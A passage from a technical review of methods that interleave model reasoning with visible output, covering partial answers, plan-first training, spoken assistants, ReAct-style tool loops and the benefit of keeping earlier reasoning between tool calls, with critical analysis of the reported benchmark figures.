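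The delayed version is also a weak baseline, because it did worse than ordinary think-then-answer. Making the model list its conclusions after the reasoning seems to have hurt its performance somewhat, so part of the 11.8-point gap between 33.1% and 44.9% may reflect that harm rather than a benefit from interleaving.

### Sooner, cheaper or more accurate

The position of the first answer is measured as a share of the output, not in seconds. The outputs in these tests were short, averaging 401 tokens for think-then-answer and 369 for interleaving with the extra reward. At 50 tokens per second, the first answer would begin after about 7 seconds with think-then-answer and just over 1 second with interleaving. The 32-second saving in the 46-second example depends on the 17% figure also holding for longer outputs, but Xie and colleagues capped theirs at 2,548 tokens.

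The share of the output that comes before the first answer can also fall without shortening the wait. If a model writes its first answer after 60 tokens, adding 300 tokens to the end of the output lowers the share but leaves the wait unchanged. A model that reasons in visible text from the start has no wait by this measure, so Xie and colleagues score their ordinary chain-of-thought baseline as zero. Partial answers therefore shorten the wait only compared with reasoning that the user can't see.

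In the abstract of their January 2026 revision, Xie and colleagues report a 12.5% gain in accuracy, 37% shorter reasoning and a first answer that comes over 80% earlier. The tables in the first version suggest that no single model achieved all three. The 12.5% equals the average of the two models' relative gains with the extra reward (19.3% and 5.7%). The 37% matches the reduction without that reward, from 401 tokens to 253, compared with 8% when the reward was used.

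| Dataset | Think-then-answer | Interleaved | Interleaved, with extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves | 711 tokens | 316 | 401 |
| Musique | 111 | 113 | 165 |
| GPQA | 415 | 315 | 433 |
| MMLU | 278 | 191 | 329 |
| MATH | 491 | 297 | 500 |

Even the 8% comes entirely from the knights and knaves dataset. On the other four datasets, the model with the extra reward wrote about 10% more than the think-then-answer model, so it would cost more and its final answer would usually arrive later. Plain interleaving saved tokens on four of the five datasets, with about the same accuracy. It would therefore be cheaper to run than the model with the extra reward, but less accurate.

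### Whether the early text is useful

An early answer may contain nothing new. In three of the paper's examples, the first visible answer just repeats a formula from the question. The reward doesn't discourage this, because a model still earns the full 0.5 if it later gives every partial answer in the key.

Partial answers can also expose mistakes. In an MMLU question about the gradient of a function, the model's partial answer gives the correct expression, option C. The model then chooses option A, which counts one term twice. The answer key printed in the paper also gives A, so the output is scored as correct. A user following the partial answers could notice the contradiction. In a MATH example, the model expands a polynomial wrongly in the fourth of its seven visible answers. Xie and colleagues point out that a user could spot this early, though only by checking the algebra.

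GPT-4o mini judged the outputs for 126 problems that all three versions had solved. Think-then-answer beat plain interleaving by 53.4% to 46.7% overall, and by 70.1% to 29.9% on the datasets outside training. The overall figure gives the 38 problems from the training datasets together as much weight as the other 88. If every problem counted equally, think-then-answer would win about 60% of the time. With the extra reward, interleaving won overall by 51.4% to 48.6% but still lost on the datasets outside training.

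This is weak evidence about what users would prefer. The judge read finished outputs and never had to wait for them. Its instructions also identified the interleaved output, described that format as giving partial answers as soon as the model derives them, and required a score for timeliness.

The tests also don't show how often the partial answers are wrong on unfamiliar tasks, because GPQA, MMLU and MATH have no answer keys for intermediate steps. A wrong partial answer could do more harm than a late one if the user acts on it. Liang and colleagues avoid some of this risk by showing a plan first.

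### Training without keys for each step

A method that needs known intermediate answers is hard to apply to most real questions. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *When to Think, When to Speak*. They tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B, the latter about four times the size of the larger model that Xie and colleagues trained. They warn that rewarding a model for early output can produce filler or claims that its reasoning doesn't yet support, so they decide what to reveal by checking it against the reasoning.

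They started with about 330,000 questions, each with a chain of reasoning and a response that gpt-oss-120b had written, and kept only those with correct outcomes. They split both texts into blocks at blank lines. The same model then judged how much of the response each opening stretch of the reasoning supported. A response block counts as supported only if it follows without any new inference or calculation, and the judge must hold it back if unsure. The number of response blocks that the user can see after reasoning block *k* is

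*L*(*k*) = the larger of *L*(*k* − 1) and the number that blocks 1 to *k* support

For example, a reasoning chain might have five blocks and its response three. If the judge finds that 0, 1, 1, 3 and 3 response blocks are supported after each reasoning block in turn, the training example places the first response block after the second reasoning block and the other two after the fourth. The fifth reasoning block, perhaps a final check, stays at the end.

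The models learned the format by imitating these examples. Every example response leads to a correct outcome, so the models got little practice at withdrawing a partial answer when they later found a mistake. Wei, Guo and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with an outcome reward.

In the table, "hidden stretch" is the average number of reasoning tokens before or between visible blocks of text.

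| Model | Version | AIME 2025 | Hidden stretch | GPQA | Hidden stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before this training | 66.3% | 17,339 | 55.9% | 8,108 |
| Qwen3-4B | Think-then-answer | 73.8% | 21,316 | 19.0% | 16,338 |
| Qwen3-4B | Interleaved, imitation only | 38.3% | 4,035 | 13.8% | 4,995 |
| Qwen3-4B | Interleaved, full training | 80.0% | 8,519 | 49.3% | 7,738 |
| Qwen3-30B | Before this training | 74.0% | 16,942 | 64.0% | 6,768 |
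| Qwen3-30B | Think-then-answer | 80.6% | 16,709 | 51.4% | 13,773 |
| Qwen3-30B | Interleaved, imitation only | 50.8% | 3,522 | 23.1% | 3,864 |
| Qwen3-30B | Interleaved, full training | 79.2% | 13,829 | 57.1% | 9,468 |

On AIME, the fully trained interleaved 4B model scored 6.2 points higher than its think-then-answer counterpart, and its stretches of hidden reasoning were 60% shorter. The 30B model scored 1.4 points lower than its counterpart, and its stretches were only 17% shorter. At 50 tokens per second, the average stretch would fall from about seven minutes to just under three for the 4B model, and from 5.6 minutes to 4.6 for the 30B model. The interleaved models also had 120 extra steps of reinforcement learning, a quarter to a third more than the think-then-answer models, which may explain some of the 4B model's gain in accuracy.

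Imitation alone gave the shortest stretches of reasoning but greatly reduced accuracy. Reinforcement learning restored the accuracy but lengthened the stretches again, almost fourfold for the 30B model on AIME. The outcome reward doesn't depend on when text becomes visible, so it gives the model no incentive to keep the early updates. Over the first 400 steps, the 4B model's average number of reasoning blocks fell from 6.0 to 3.7. With an added reward for shorter blocks, the average rose to 7.5 instead, but accuracy recovered more slowly. Under that reward, as under the conditional one from Xie and colleagues, every correct output scores higher than every wrong one.

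Even the fully trained 30B model showed most of its response late. On AIME, its average visible token came at position 16,375 in the output, compared with 16,995 for think-then-answer.

Training mainly on mathematics made both formats worse than the original models at other tasks. The original 30B model was 6.9 points more accurate than the interleaved one on GPQA. It scored 72.2% to the interleaved model's 54.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and 56.6% to 31.8% on KOR-Bench, which tests reasoning from unfamiliar rules. Its hidden stretches were also shorter on all three tests. Wei and colleagues show that interleaving can limit the damage from this training on some tests, particularly GPQA, but outside mathematics a user of the 30B model would have been better off without the training.

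### Waiting in seconds

Developers of speech systems have a stronger reason to fill the wait, because a long silence interrupts a conversation. *Thinking-while-speaking* (2026) describes a speech model that alternates between reasoning and talking. Xie and colleagues used only reinforcement learning to teach their models to interleave, but this model first learned the pattern from examples because its developers expected rewards to be too rare otherwise. It switches between the two with a single token instead of a pair of tags, which saves a few tokens each time.

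In *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026), the model fills the silence while it reasons with short remarks about the reasoning it has completed. For most questions, listeners heard something almost immediately, even when the reasoning took a long time. But when nothing regulated the remarks, they added 19.9 seconds of overhead. Listeners have to hear a partial answer through before they get the rest, whereas readers can skim one on a screen.

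People reading text may not mind a short wait. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people did writing and advice tasks with GPT-4o, with the first token of every response delayed by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay made little difference to how people used the model. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the responses as less thoughtful and less useful than did those who waited 9 or 20, and many participants took the delay as a sign that the model was deliberating. Long waits sometimes caused frustration or doubts about reliability.

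The participants received only complete answers, and none waited for minutes, so the experiment can't show whether partial answers would help while a model spends seven minutes on AIME problems. But Xie and colleagues' outputs were so short that their format would cut the wait from about 7 seconds to 1, and Tan and colleagues found no sign that people value a reduction of that size.

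## Showing a plan first and deciding what to reveal when

A plan is less risky to show early than a partial answer, because the user can catch a misreading before the model does most of its reasoning. Liang and colleagues at Google DeepMind built PLANTAIN around this idea in December 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Their models showed a plan after about a third as many reasoning tokens as think-then-answer used before its answer. The evidence for better accuracy is weaker, and a language model instead of a person reviewed the plans.

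### Training a model to plan first

Liang and colleagues started with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Telling the models to plan first didn't work, because they often put the plan in their hidden reasoning and then answered as usual. So the researchers had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write 125 examples for the smaller models to imitate. Fifty were programming tasks that asked for an outline, then code, then tests of the code, with some reasoning before each. Another 50 joined two short programming problems into one prompt, and 25 asked for several solutions to the same problem.

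The researchers cut off each stretch of reasoning after 256 tokens to stop the larger model from spending its whole output on reasoning. Much of the shorter wait may come from this limit, since the smaller models learned from examples in which the outline always came early.

The second stage was reinforcement learning with this reward:

*r* = format × (1 + tests passed + outline quality + test block)

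Format is 1 if the response has all the required sections in the right order, and 0 otherwise. "Tests passed" is the share of the benchmark's own tests that the code passes. A language model scores the outline between 0 and 1, and the last term is 1 if the response includes a block of tests. Code that passes 80% of the tests, with an outline score of 0.5 and a test block, gets a reward of 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.3. The same code without an outline gets 0, so the model can't increase its reward by going back to think-then-answer.

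The formula gives an impressive outline as much weight as working code. A response with a perfect outline score and code that fails every test earns 3, the same as fully working code with an outline score of 0. A response also earns the point for its test block even if the tests are useless.

### A rejected plan and a second attempt

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to query a database of gas stations and their customers to find who had the least consumption in "LAM" in 2012. LAM is a customer segment, but the model's plan treats it as a country. To find the country, the plan links the monthly consumption records to the gas stations, which is impossible because those records list a customer but no gas station. The query that follows repeats both mistakes and would fail.

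The paper doesn't show a user rejecting this plan, but its method, Rewind-and-Repeat, allows it. If the user rejects the plan, the software returns to the original question, adds the plan to a list of failed ones and prompts the model for a different one. The model might then propose linking the consumption records to the customer list, keeping only customers in the LAM segment, and finding the one with the smallest total for 2012. If the user accepts, the model continues reasoning from the new plan and writes the query.

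The user can only accept or reject a plan. They can't explain that LAM is a customer segment, so the model isn't told what was wrong and may make the same mistake in another form. If the model runs out of attempts, the software picks one of the rejected plans at random and continues with it.

Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the model writes five plans at once and the user picks the best.

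### A shorter wait for a plan

They tested the models on MATH-500, beginner-level Python problems, database questions like the one above and questions about long texts. The table gives averages over the four, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. In the row for rejecting answers, the judge reviews the finished answer and can make the model start again.

| Method | 4B accuracy | 4B tokens before first response | 8B accuracy | 8B tokens before first response |
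|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 52.4% | 0 | 54.8% | 0 |
| Think-then-answer | 56.9% | 1,419 | 59.0% | 1,538 |
| Think-then-answer, rejecting answers | 60.5% | 3,169 | 63.6% | 3,348 |
| Plan first | 58.8% | 516 | 61.6% | 520 |
| Plan first, best of five plans | 61.1% | 556 | 63.3% | 613 |
| Plan first, rejecting plans | 61.8% | 546 | 64.8% | 571 |

At 50 tokens per second, the wait falls from about 30 seconds to 10, but after 10 seconds the user has only a plan. The paper defines a measure of total tokens per problem but leaves it out of its results tables, so they don't show whether the final answer arrives sooner or takes fewer tokens. Choosing among five plans probably takes many tokens. The 4B model uses 556 reasoning tokens per plan, so five plans would take nearly 2,800 before it starts on the solution, about twice what think-then-answer uses for all its reasoning.

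Rejecting finished answers was only 1.3 points less accurate than rejecting plans for the 4B model and 1.2 points for the 8B, even though the paper lists it among the methods that used the original models, without PLANTAIN training. The main advantage of rejecting plans is therefore speed, though the paper overstates it. Its claimed sevenfold reduction compares 578 tokens with 4,079 for the 4B model on MATH-500. The 578 tokens lead up to the first plan, even if the judge rejects it. The 4,079 tokens appear to include restarts, since the same model normally reasons for only 1,492 tokens before answering. Without restarts, the difference would be about 2.6-fold.

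### Baselines that ran out of tokens

Doubling the token limit removed much of PLANTAIN's lead in accuracy.

| Method | 4B, 4,096 tokens | 4B, 8,192 tokens | 8B, 4,096 tokens | 8B, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-then-answer | 56.9% | 59.8% | 59.0% | 63.5% |
| Plan first | 58.8% | 60.9% | 61.6% | 64.5% |
| Plan first, rejecting plans | 61.8% | 62.2% | 64.8% | 65.4% |

When the output limit was raised, the 8B model's lead with plan rejection over think-then-answer shrank from 5.8 points to 1.9, because think-then-answer gained 4.5 points and plan rejection only 0.6. According to the paper, many think-then-answer outputs hit the limit, and the researchers then had to prompt the model for an answer. Part of the original lead therefore came from cutting off the baseline. The gain of about 6% in the paper's abstract seems to come from the 5.8-point figure.

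Other tests of the same model suggest that even 8,192 tokens may be tight. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B wrote 5,640 tokens on average on MATH-500 and scored 94.4%. PLANTAIN's best score on that benchmark was 89.6%. Planning first seems to help a small model answer within a tight limit, but Liang and colleagues didn't test whether it still helps when the model has enough tokens to finish.

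Some of the plan-first model's remaining lead may be real, because more tokens wouldn't bring every chain of reasoning to a correct answer. In one geometry problem, the think-then-answer model ends up repeating "Wait no", while the plan-first model finds the correct area.

The comparison also mixes the effects of format and training, because only the plan-first models received extra training, through imitation and reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by training their think-then-answer models too.

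Some figures in the paper's text disagree with its tables. The text gives 88.2% on MATH-500 for the 8B think-then-answer model, which would beat the 85.2% for planning first, but the table gives 83.0%. The 88.2% matches the result at 8,192 tokens, so it probably comes from the wrong run.

The paper's account of its training data is also inconsistent. It says in several places that training used only code, but elsewhere MATH-500 is named as training data, and an appendix lists 50 training prompts that each combine two MATH-500 problems. The benchmark has 500 problems, and the paper's statistics on rejected plans cover all of them. If the appendix is right, up to a fifth of the test problems were also in the training data.

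### A language model in place of the user

The language model that judged the plans was given the question and the plan but not the hidden reasoning. It was told to check that the plan was complete, feasible, clear and in line with what the user seemed to want. A real user knows what they meant, but the judge, like the model it was judging, had only the question. The experiments therefore test whether a second opinion improves plans for fairly clear questions, not whether users can correct a misunderstanding, which was the reason for the format. The LAM plan is clear and detailed, so a judge with these instructions might well approve it.

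The judge rejected about 22% of first plans. It approved 62% of the replacements at the first retry and a further 21% at the second. The paper also reports 81.6% accuracy on the questions with rejected plans, but that figure is doubtful and probably reflects how often the judge approved a new plan. On three of the four benchmarks, the reported accuracy exactly equals the sum of the two approval rates. On database questions it is 85.0%, although no version of the model got more than 34.3% of all database questions right.

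The change in overall accuracy is a better guide. On MATH-500, the judge rejected 120 first plans, and plan rejection added a net 12 correct answers for the 4B model and 21 for the 8B. The paper doesn't specify which model wrote those 120 plans, but either way most rejections didn't turn a wrong answer into a right one.

Reviewing plans also takes time. In the 46-second example, a user who rejects a bad plan after 10 seconds avoids waiting another 36 seconds. If 22% of plans are bad, that saves an average of about 8 seconds per question. If the model waits for approval, a user who takes longer than 8 seconds to read each plan loses time overall. Plans make more sense for tasks that run for many minutes.

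User studies suggest that people can improve plans but may trust them too readily. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users who took part in planning and execution helped fix imperfect plans and wrong actions, but taking part didn't make their trust match the quality of the results. The authors note that well-written plans can look trustworthy at first glance. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found that explanations made people better at judging whether a plan was correct but barely changed how much they trusted it.

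### Revealing only what the reasoning supports

PLANTAIN always shows its plan first. In *When to Think, When to Speak*, Wei and colleagues instead trained models to choose when to reveal each part of a response. In their training examples, each part appears only when the reasoning so far supports it.

How early this method can show text depends on the order of the response. Suppose the answer to the question about *The Magic Flute* begins "About 1.9 million people live in Vienna." The reasoning supports that sentence only after the last step, so nothing can appear earlier and the format becomes think-then-answer. A response that begins by naming Mozart can start after the first step. This limitation matters because many good answers begin with their conclusion. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the problem but leave it to future work.

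The paper's formal objective discourages filler such as "Let me look into that," because it penalizes late content and doesn't count generic acknowledgments as content. The main experiments omit this penalty and use only the outcome reward, which gives no credit for filler.

The paper's most favorable measure of waiting, the average length of a hidden stretch of reasoning, can fall even when the user sees almost nothing sooner. Suppose a model reasons for 20,000 tokens and shows one sentence after the first 19,000. The two hidden stretches average 10,000 tokens, half the original 20,000, but the user still waits 19,000 tokens for the first sentence. The average position at which visible blocks begin is harder to improve this way. The table shows how much each measure fell compared with think-then-answer models that had similar training.

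| Model and test | Average hidden stretch | Average start of a visible block |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 60% shorter | 16% earlier |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 | 17% shorter | 2% earlier |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 53% shorter | 4% earlier |
| Qwen3-30B, GPQA | 31% shorter | 7% earlier |

At 50 tokens per second, the 4B model's visible blocks on AIME start after 5.9 minutes on average, instead of 7.1. The paper defines a measure of when the first substantive text appears, which would be closer to what a user notices, but doesn't report it in its results tables. On GPQA, the original 4B model started its answer after 8,108 tokens, while the interleaved model's visible blocks began at token 15,709 on average. The new training caused most of the wait that interleaving was meant to reduce.

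Interleaving hardly changed total output length, which ranged from about 10% shorter to about 2.5% longer than that of the think-then-answer models on the programming and unfamiliar-rules tests. On programming, the 4B model scored just over 39% in both formats. On unfamiliar rules, it scored 33.0% with interleaving and 19.5% with think-then-answer. The original model did much better than either version, with 66.9% on programming and 52.6% on unfamiliar rules.

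### Assistants that reason while they talk

A spoken assistant can work on its next sentence while the current one is playing. In *STITCH*, Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a speech model to alternate between hidden reasoning and short pieces of speech. Each piece lasts about two seconds and takes 39 tokens to produce. At 80 tokens per second, the model can generate 160 tokens in that time, leaving up to 121 for reasoning, of which the researchers used 100.

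One version speaks before it reasons, so its first words come as early as those of a model with no hidden reasoning. On five sets of mathematics word problems, it averaged 78.0%, compared with 79.1% for a model that finished reasoning first and 63.0% for one that didn't reason. On GSM8K, the hardest of the five, it scored 56.7%, eight points below the model that reasoned first. Speaking early lowers average accuracy only slightly, partly because the first piece of speech usually restates the question.

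The method suits short chains of reasoning. At 100 reasoning tokens for every two seconds of speech, a 2,000-token chain would need 40 seconds of talking. Chiang and colleagues removed training examples in which the reasoning would have lasted longer than the reply.

Meta's system in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* doesn't tie the amount of speech to the amount of reasoning. One model reasons continuously, while a much smaller one produces single-sentence remarks about the question and the reasoning so far. If the speech runs out, the software requests another remark. When the reasoning ends, the software cancels any waiting remarks but lets the current one finish.

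On spoken mathematics questions, this cut the average silence from 12.8 seconds to 0.4. Accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 88.5% for reasoning in silence. But the last remark often outlasted the reasoning and delayed the final response by 4.3 seconds on average.

Those figures assume the model generates 40 tokens per second. At 160 tokens per second, the remarks delayed the response by 5.7 seconds, while the same amount of silent reasoning would take about 3.2 seconds in total. With a model that fast, silent reasoning would be better for anyone who mainly wants the answer.

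Raters preferred the talking version to complete silence in 85% of comparisons and found it more responsive in 99%. The test covered 50 questions, with three raters for each. It didn't compare the remarks with a fixed phrase such as "Let me think," which is much simpler to add.

### When later reasoning overturns early text

Early text can mislead the user, and it can also cause errors in the model's later output because it stays in the context and influences what comes next. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) examines an extreme case in diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right. Such a model can fix its final answer while the reasoning above it is still unfinished. In a controlled test, delaying the answer improved accuracy on all three models, although the test format encouraged early answers.

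Waiting until the model seems sure isn't a reliable safeguard. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) tracks which answer a model favors before it writes one. In some tests, a strong early preference was little better than chance at indicating that the answer had settled, because the model sometimes switched later. A settled preference can also be wrong.

A correction from the user may not fix the work either. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that models sometimes acknowledge a correction without changing their work, most visibly in coding, where later code builds on early assumptions. The overall gap between acknowledging and revising was small, and Gemini 2.5 Flash revised slightly more often than it acknowledged. Still, the finding is a reason to correct a plan before the model starts writing code. When a plan is rejected, PLANTAIN makes the model start again from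 the question, but keeps the rejected plan in the prompt as something to avoid.

PLANTAIN has no step for revising a plan once the user has accepted it. If the reasoning later shows that the plan was wrong, the model must depart from it without prompting. In the LAM example, the model follows the faulty plan to the end.

In Wei and colleagues' method, the model holds text back until its reasoning supports it. Later reasoning can add to what the user has seen but isn't supposed to contradict it. This guards against unsupported claims but not against mistaken reasoning. Wei and colleagues didn't measure how often early text was unsupported or contradicted the final answer.

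STITCH carries less risk at the start because restating the question commits the model to little. Later speech usually repeats results that the model has already worked out. In about 5% of GSM8K replies, though, the speech contained a calculation that the model hadn't yet done in its hidden reasoning.

Meta's system adds its spoken remarks to the reasoning before it writes the final response, to keep the response consistent with what the listener has heard. This is a drawback when a remark is wrong. In one example, a leaking boat takes on two liters of water for every ten feet it travels, and the shore is 64 seconds away. The model says that the shore is 64 feet away, which would mean 12.8 liters. In a simulated conversation, after the user interrupts to correct this, the model gets the right answer, 16 liters. The researchers haven't built the interruption feature, and they don't describe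 training the model to correct its own remarks.

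## Reasoning between tool calls

Tool calls, unlike partial answers and early plans, give the model new information, and a model that reasons again after reading it can change course. Agents, models that work through a task by calling tools, now commonly do this. Reasoning between calls usually gives better results than calling tools with no reasoning, but it uses more tokens. Few experiments test whether the same amount of reasoning before the first call would work as well.

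### The ReAct loop

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, a few handwritten examples of a three-part loop. The model writes a thought (a short stretch of reasoning) and then an action, such as a search. The software carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the text, and the model writes its next thought. For factual questions, the model could open a Wikipedia page and read the first five sentences, find the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, or finish with an answer.

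The loop was tested on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and on FEVER, where the task is to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought, no search | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Search, no reasoning | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote of 21 chains of thought | 33.4% | 60.4% |
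| ReAct, then the vote if it finds no answer | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| The vote, then ReAct if fewer than half agree | 34.2% | 64.6% |

ReAct did better than search without reasoning on both tests, but on HotpotQA it did worse than plain chain of thought, which couldn't look anything up. To find out why, Yao and colleagues read samples of right and wrong answers from both methods and sorted the wrong ones by cause.

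| Cause of the wrong answer | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, including repeating the same steps | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | not applicable |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer, worded differently from the key | 29% | 28% |

The loop largely replaced one kind of error with another. Multiplying these shares by each method's error rate suggests that plain chain of thought got about 40% of all questions wrong because of invented facts and 11% because of faulty reasoning. ReAct got about 34% wrong because of faulty reasoning and 17% because of unhelpful searches. It often failed by repeating the same thought and action until it ran out of steps. Yao and colleagues think the fixed alternation made the model's reasoning less flexible, and that the model had trouble recovering from useless search results. The shares are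 rough because each sample had only around 50 answers.

ReAct's correct answers rested on invented facts or reasoning less often than chain of thought's did (6% versus 14%).

ReAct did much better on tasks that consist mostly of actions. ALFWorld is a text game in which the player does household chores, such as finding a piece of paper and examining it under a lamp. In this game, the model decided when to write a thought. With the best of six prompts, it completed 71% of games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it bought a product that met every requirement in 40.0% of attempts, compared with 30.1% without thoughts and 59.6% for human experts.

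The content of the thoughts mattered too. When the thoughts in the examples only described the current state and the remaining goal, the best ALFWorld score fell to 53%. With these narrower thoughts, the model often looked for objects in unlikely places or misjudged whether it had finished a step.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that interleaving caused these gains. It attributes ReAct's success on tasks like ALFWorld to examples that closely resemble the task, and reports that small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, can hurt performance. These findings are a good reason to distrust the absolute scores. The resemblance doesn't fully explain the 26-point gap on ALFWorld, because the prompts without thoughts used the same games as examples. But thoughts in a closely matching example may give the model more to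 copy.

Training reduces this dependence on examples. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller PaLM models on 3,000 ReAct transcripts that had ended in correct answers. For these models, ReAct went from the worst of four methods on HotpotQA to the best, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model.

### Learning to search by trial and error

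Reinforcement learning removed the need for example transcripts. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instructs Qwen2.5 models to reason every time they receive new information and lets them search as often as they like. When a model closes a pair of search tags, the software pauses it, runs the query, inserts the top three passages between "information" tags and lets the model resume. The model is rewarded only if its final answer exactly matches the answer key.

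The training algorithm would normally reinforce every token in a successful output, including passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Jin and colleagues excluded the retrieved tokens, so only the model's own text affected training. With the larger model, this raised average accuracy across seven question sets from 34.3% to 43.1%.

| Method | 7B, average | 7B, HotpotQA | 3B, average |
|---|---|---|---|
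| Chain of thought, no search | 10.6% | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| One search before answering | 30.4% | 29.9% | 27.0% |
| Prompted to alternate reasoning and search | 23.9% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 27.6% | 24.2% | 22.9% |
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 43.3% | 30.3% |

Without training, alternating between reasoning and search was worse than searching once at the start. After training, alternating was 12.7 points better than the single search for the 7B model, which is the 41% relative improvement reported in the paper's abstract. The 3B model gained much less. On Bamboogle, one of the seven test sets, the 3B model scored 8.8% when trained with search and 22.4% when trained without it.

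None of these baselines isolates the effect of reasoning between searches, because the single-search method wasn't trained with reinforcement learning and the trained baseline couldn't search. The paper doesn't include the most useful comparison, a model trained to search repeatedly without reasoning in between. Its results do show that a simple outcome reward can teach a model the whole loop of reasoning and searching. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, describes a similar method that also needs no worked examples of the reasoning.

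### From research method to product feature

Anthropic at first offered reasoning between calls as a separate tool. This "think" tool, released in 2025, only recorded a thought. Anthropic recommended it for long chains of calls, detailed company policies and decisions in which mistakes have serious consequences. For simpler uses of tools, it recommended reasoning before the response. The Decoder reported that Claude did 54% better than its baseline in a test of airline customer service that included the tool.

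Claude 4 models could also reason between calls without a special tool, but developers had to request this with a setting dated May 14, 2025, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. When the Chinese company MiniMax released its M2 model that October, it thought most models didn't fully support reasoning between calls, with Claude the main exception. vLLM, an open-source program for running models on one's own hardware, now supports it for M2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

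By October 2026, researchers could run models from most of the leading developers with reasoning between tool calls. *When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 as ReAct-style agents. The length of their reasoning varied widely. On AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps, GPT-5.5 averaged 1,002 reasoning tokens per task and completed 91.1% of tasks, while GLM-5.3 averaged 17,142 and completed 77.6%. Some of the models also took actions without writing any reasoning first.

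### An error that a second look can correct

Suppose someone asks for Vienna's population density, and the model has a search engine and a calculator. The table compares a model that reasons only at the start with one that also reasons after each tool result.

| Step | Reasoning only at the start | Reasoning after each result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | *Find the population and the area, then divide.* | *Find the population and the area, then divide.* |
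| Search result | 2 million inhabitants, 41,500 hectares | 2 million inhabitants, 41,500 hectares |
| Reasoning | None | *The area is in hectares. That makes 415 square kilometers.* |
| Calculator | 2,000,000 / 41,500 = 48 | 2,000,000 / 415 = 4,819 |
| Reasoning | None | *That is plausible for a large city.* |
| Answer | About 48 people | About 4,800 people |

The plan was sound, but it couldn't account for the search result being in hectares. Both models read that result. The one on the left might still have converted the units without writing out the steps, but it had to do so while writing the calculation. The other model could work out the conversion first, and it had another chance to notice a mistake afterwards, since 48 people per square kilometer would be very few for a city.

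But reasoning can lead an agent to skip a tool call that would have worked, or to make a worse one. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that did a calculation in its reasoning, got it wrong and never ran the code that would have given the right answer. In another case, the agent settled on a guess and searched for confirmation, while a version without reasoning sent a neutral query and found the answer at once. In a third, the agent concluded that an online document was inaccessible without trying to open it.

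### Why the reasoning has to go back

A model stops writing when it calls a tool. The customer's software runs the tool and sends a new request with the conversation so far and the result. The model no longer has access to anything the software leaves out of that request.

If the software returns the calls and results but drops the reasoning, the model has a record of what it did but not why. In the Vienna example, the search result still gives the area in hectares, but the conversion to square kilometers is lost because it was in the reasoning. If the user's question also required a comparison with Berlin, the model might have to convert the figure again or might fail to. Over dozens of calls, it can also lose track of which explanations it has ruled out.

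Early software for M2 often failed to send the model's earlier reasoning back to it. MiniMax (2025) traced this fault to OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, a widely copied format for sending requests, which had no way to return the reasoning. Some applications dropped the reasoning even when the interface allowed it. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* attributes much of the early feedback about M2's performance gaps to this mistake. The fix can be a single line of code. In vLLM's example, the program adds the model's reasoning to the same message as its tool call before sending the result.

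MiniMax measured the difference on five benchmarks:

| Test | Reasoning dropped | Reasoning kept | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.2 | 69.4 | 2.2 |
| Tau² (customer service) | 64.0 | 87.0 | 23.0 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 31.4 | 44.0 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 67.9 | 75.7 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 66.0 | 72.0 | 6.0 |

On Tau², the score rose from 64 to 87. The gain on software repair was small enough that a few lucky runs could account for much of it, and MiniMax doesn't give the number of runs. This gain may be smaller because a coding agent's work is saved in the files it has edited, while a customer-service agent has to remember which rules apply and what it has already established.

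MiniMax's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes the gains as particularly large for web search and software engineering but gives no supporting figures. The earlier post contradicts this claim for software engineering.

The comparison also provides only limited evidence about interleaving in general. MiniMax designed M2 to work with its earlier reasoning in view, so removing that reasoning puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. A model trained to work without old reasoning might lose much less. Both versions could still reason before every call, so the comparison measures the effect of keeping earlier reasoning, not the effect of reasoning between calls.

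In *DeepTool*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve mathematics problems by alternating between reasoning and running code. As in the previous comparison, keeping the reasoning improved results, in this case on all seven benchmarks. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.0%, or 10 more correct answers out of 240 (30 problems with eight attempts at each). The relative gain was only 3.2% on the easier MATH-500.

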